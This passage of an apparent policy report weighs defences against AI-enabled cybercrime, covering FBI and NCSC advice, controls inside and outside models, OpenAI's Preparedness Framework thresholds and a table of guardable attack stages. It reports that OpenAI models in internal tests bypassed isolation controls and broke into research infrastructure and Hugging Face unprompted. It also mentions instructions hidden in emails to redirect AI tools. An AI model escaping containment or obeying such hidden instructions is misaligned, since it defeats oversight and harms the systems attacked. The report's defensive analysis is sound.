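But the NCSC was judging what good practice could prevent, and most organisations don't follow good practice consistently. Verizon found organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the threat was growing because attackers could now find and exploit, at scale, weaknesses that organisations had previously tolerated.

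Partial improvements to defenses may also help less against agents than against people. Suppose a network has 200 places where a weakness could be, and ten of them are still open. A person who has time to try five at random has about a 23% chance of finding an opening. If the defenders close nine of the ten, that chance falls to 2.5%. An agent that tries all 200 still finds the last opening. The fixes help against that agent only if they close every opening or the remaining one gives access to nothing important.

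The FBI's advice in December fits this reasoning. The FBI says agents rapidly combine several minor configuration mistakes to gain administrative control, and it recommends fixing the weaknesses that lie on a path to critical systems instead of simply working down a list ordered by severity. It also recommends short-lived machine credentials with narrow permissions, so that a stolen one soon stops working. An organisation that follows this advice still defends stages that agents make easy, but it focuses on the points many attacks would have to pass through.

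The FBI also recommends a check close to the cash-out: a person should approve any payment, change to records or change of settings that an AI system starts after reading untrusted outside material. This is because an offender can hide instructions in an email or invoice to trick a company's AI tool into taking unauthorised actions. The advice is narrower than the human approval for payments in general that some summaries describe. It would not protect a company whose employee believes a fraudster and approves the payment.

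British and American officials differ somewhat in how much they trust automated defences. The FBI wants basic containment to run without waiting for a person. David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, has warned that autonomous AI defences are not yet mature enough to rely on, and expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. The positions are compatible if containment follows simple rules, such as revoking a credential used in two countries at once, rather than an AI system's judgement.

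The NCSC emphasises established practice even though it considers the threat changed. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* describes progress in the leading models as changing "the risk calculus for all organisations". For most organisations, the basics deserve priority because so many common weaknesses are still unfixed. An organisation that has already fixed them gains more from detecting intruders and containing them quickly.

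### Controls inside and outside the model

People also disagree about whether to restrict the AI model or the places where people use its output. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that defences against misuse should be mainly outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email often lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, because the deception may be in the link or in who receives the message. An email provider or web browser has more of that information.

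The argument fits fraud and biology well, because the requests in such projects can look ordinary and a bank or DNA supplier can act whichever model the offender used. It fits network break-ins less well, because an AI developer that sees an agent attacking a live network has much more context than one that sees a single email, and may be able to stop the attack before the victim notices.

AI developers want controls at several points. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company contains models in isolated environments during research, monitors the models' behaviour when its own staff use them, and tries to prevent large-scale misuse once they are released to the public. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing the main training runs of their strongest models.

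Some AI misconduct involves no outside offender, so only the developer can prevent it at the source. During internal security tests, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models had reduced safeguards for the test and no instructions to attack Hugging Face. They didn't need a customer account, a bank or a supplier, so safeguards at those points would not have stopped them.

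Such controls are expensive. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring of models in training, evaluation and internal use adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. That cost falls mainly on the developer, but filters also hinder customers when they refuse legitimate work.

Developers don't claim that their own controls are sufficient. OpenAI wants governments to require developers, the companies that host or deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. It also calls for action on insecure software and underfunded maintenance, and for giving defenders advanced AI while they have an advantage, which may be temporary. For influence operations, OpenAI says in its governance framework that monitoring after release may be more useful than testing the model beforehand.

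The two sides disagree mainly about which defences should come first. Controls inside a model can stop a dangerous request immediately, but they don't stop an offender who uses a different model. Controls outside the model take longer to spread across thousands of organisations, but they keep working when capable open-weight models become available. This favours using model controls to gain time to put the outside controls in place.

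### Bottlenecks in safety frameworks

OpenAI's 2025 framework, which determines how the company treats its models, rates a model's cyber capability as "High" if the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI reasoned that removing these bottlenecks could upset the balance between attackers and defenders by increasing the number of attacks, even if the attacks were of familiar kinds.

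A High rating requires stronger security for the model and safeguards against misuse before release. It also commits OpenAI to helping improve cyber defence more widely. But the framework doesn't identify the bottlenecks or the stage that will limit attackers once a model has removed them. OpenAI therefore treats the removal of a bottleneck as a reason to control the model, but doesn't use it to decide which remaining stage to protect.

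*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the High threshold for being vague and for requiring automation, when AI might greatly help human attackers before it automates their work. The wording leaves some room for such cases, because automation follows the word "including". In a later post, OpenAI described High without mentioning bottlenecks. A model could qualify by developing working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or by meaningfully assisting with complex and stealthy intrusions, so this description clearly covers a model that helps a person.

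The *Frontier Governance Framework* returns to the original idea in the second of its three cyber tiers, which covers models that substantially help "small organizations" by removing bottlenecks. The reference to small organizations usefully clarifies whose bottlenecks count, since a stage that stops a small gang may be routine for a state. OpenAI's examples include both long, stealthy campaigns and short, aggressive ones, and the two kinds of attacker face different limits.

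OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would also change the Preparedness Framework to combine its safeguards for training and release and to reflect the abilities of future models. It didn't say in the announcement whether the new version will still define High in terms of bottlenecks. That definition already does little to distinguish the company's newest models, because OpenAI rated several earlier models High, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra has since passed the next threshold.

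The Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or new kinds of attack that a model can plan and carry out from a general goal. Neither criterion covers getting paid, so a model could reach this highest level while an extortionist still depended on the same exchanges as before. A framework meant to estimate harm would also have to cover later stages such as payment.

The July 2026 research agenda by Gekker and colleagues addresses this gap by calling for ways to connect AI capabilities to their effects on security and society. Analyzing capability bottlenecks would do that by showing which real limit a new ability removes. The agenda draws on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. They didn't rank this work among their ten most important priorities, but they ranked better sharing of threat information and incident reports second in importance and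 sixth in cost-effectiveness.

The analysis would depend on that sharing, because neither AI developers nor banks see whole projects. Several people who wrote the agenda have a commercial interest in some of its recommendations because they work for Irregular, which sells tests and audits to AI companies. RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether such interests had influenced the recommendations.

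### Candidate stages compared

The table includes both hard and easy stages, because an easy one may still be worth guarding. The last column applies to an offender who wants to continue and has some money to spend. There is little evidence on the effects of any of these safeguards, and most of it covers what happened at the guarded stage, not how much harm the safeguard prevented overall.

| Stage | Who can act | Cost to legitimate users | Evidence of effect | Ease of displacement |
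|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in through known flaws or weak logins | Every organisation, with its software suppliers | Staff time, interruptions for updates, extra login steps | The NCSC thinks established practice would stop nearly all the attacks it has seen | Easy while other organisations stay unprotected |
| Staying unnoticed in a network | The victim's security staff or the firm it hires | Interrupted work when a system isolates the wrong machine | Current agents are noisy, and AISI's staff stopped its runaway agents within about an hour of discovering them | Moderate: a slower or quieter attack, or a less watchful victim |
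| Using a capable AI model | Developers, cloud providers and customers whose credentials thieves want | Refused requests and identity checks, especially for security workers and scientists | Controls kept some offenders from the strongest models, but banned users often returned | Easy for work that weaker or open-weight models can do, harder for the rest |
| Persuading a victim to make a large payment | Banks, dating platforms, friends and relatives | Delays and unwelcome questions | A small trial found that video checks detect many fakes, but they can't detect a dishonest real person | Easy if the offender can hire people |
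| Receiving and moving the money | Banks, exchanges and card networks | Delayed or refused payments, frozen accounts | Almost every spam seller's account that drew a complaint closed within 30 days, though most sellers found another bank | Moderate: a new bank could take weeks to find and the old one could keep large sums |
| Obtaining synthetic DNA | Suppliers, with regulators to make screening universal | Identity checks and slower orders for researchers | No measured effect on attacks, and AI models without safeguards can weaken the screening software | Easy while some suppliers don't screen, much harder if all do |
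| Obtaining nuclear material | Governments and licensed operators | High for each user, but there are few users | OpenAI counts access to material among the significant barriers, without measuring the effect of controls | Hard for anyone but a state |
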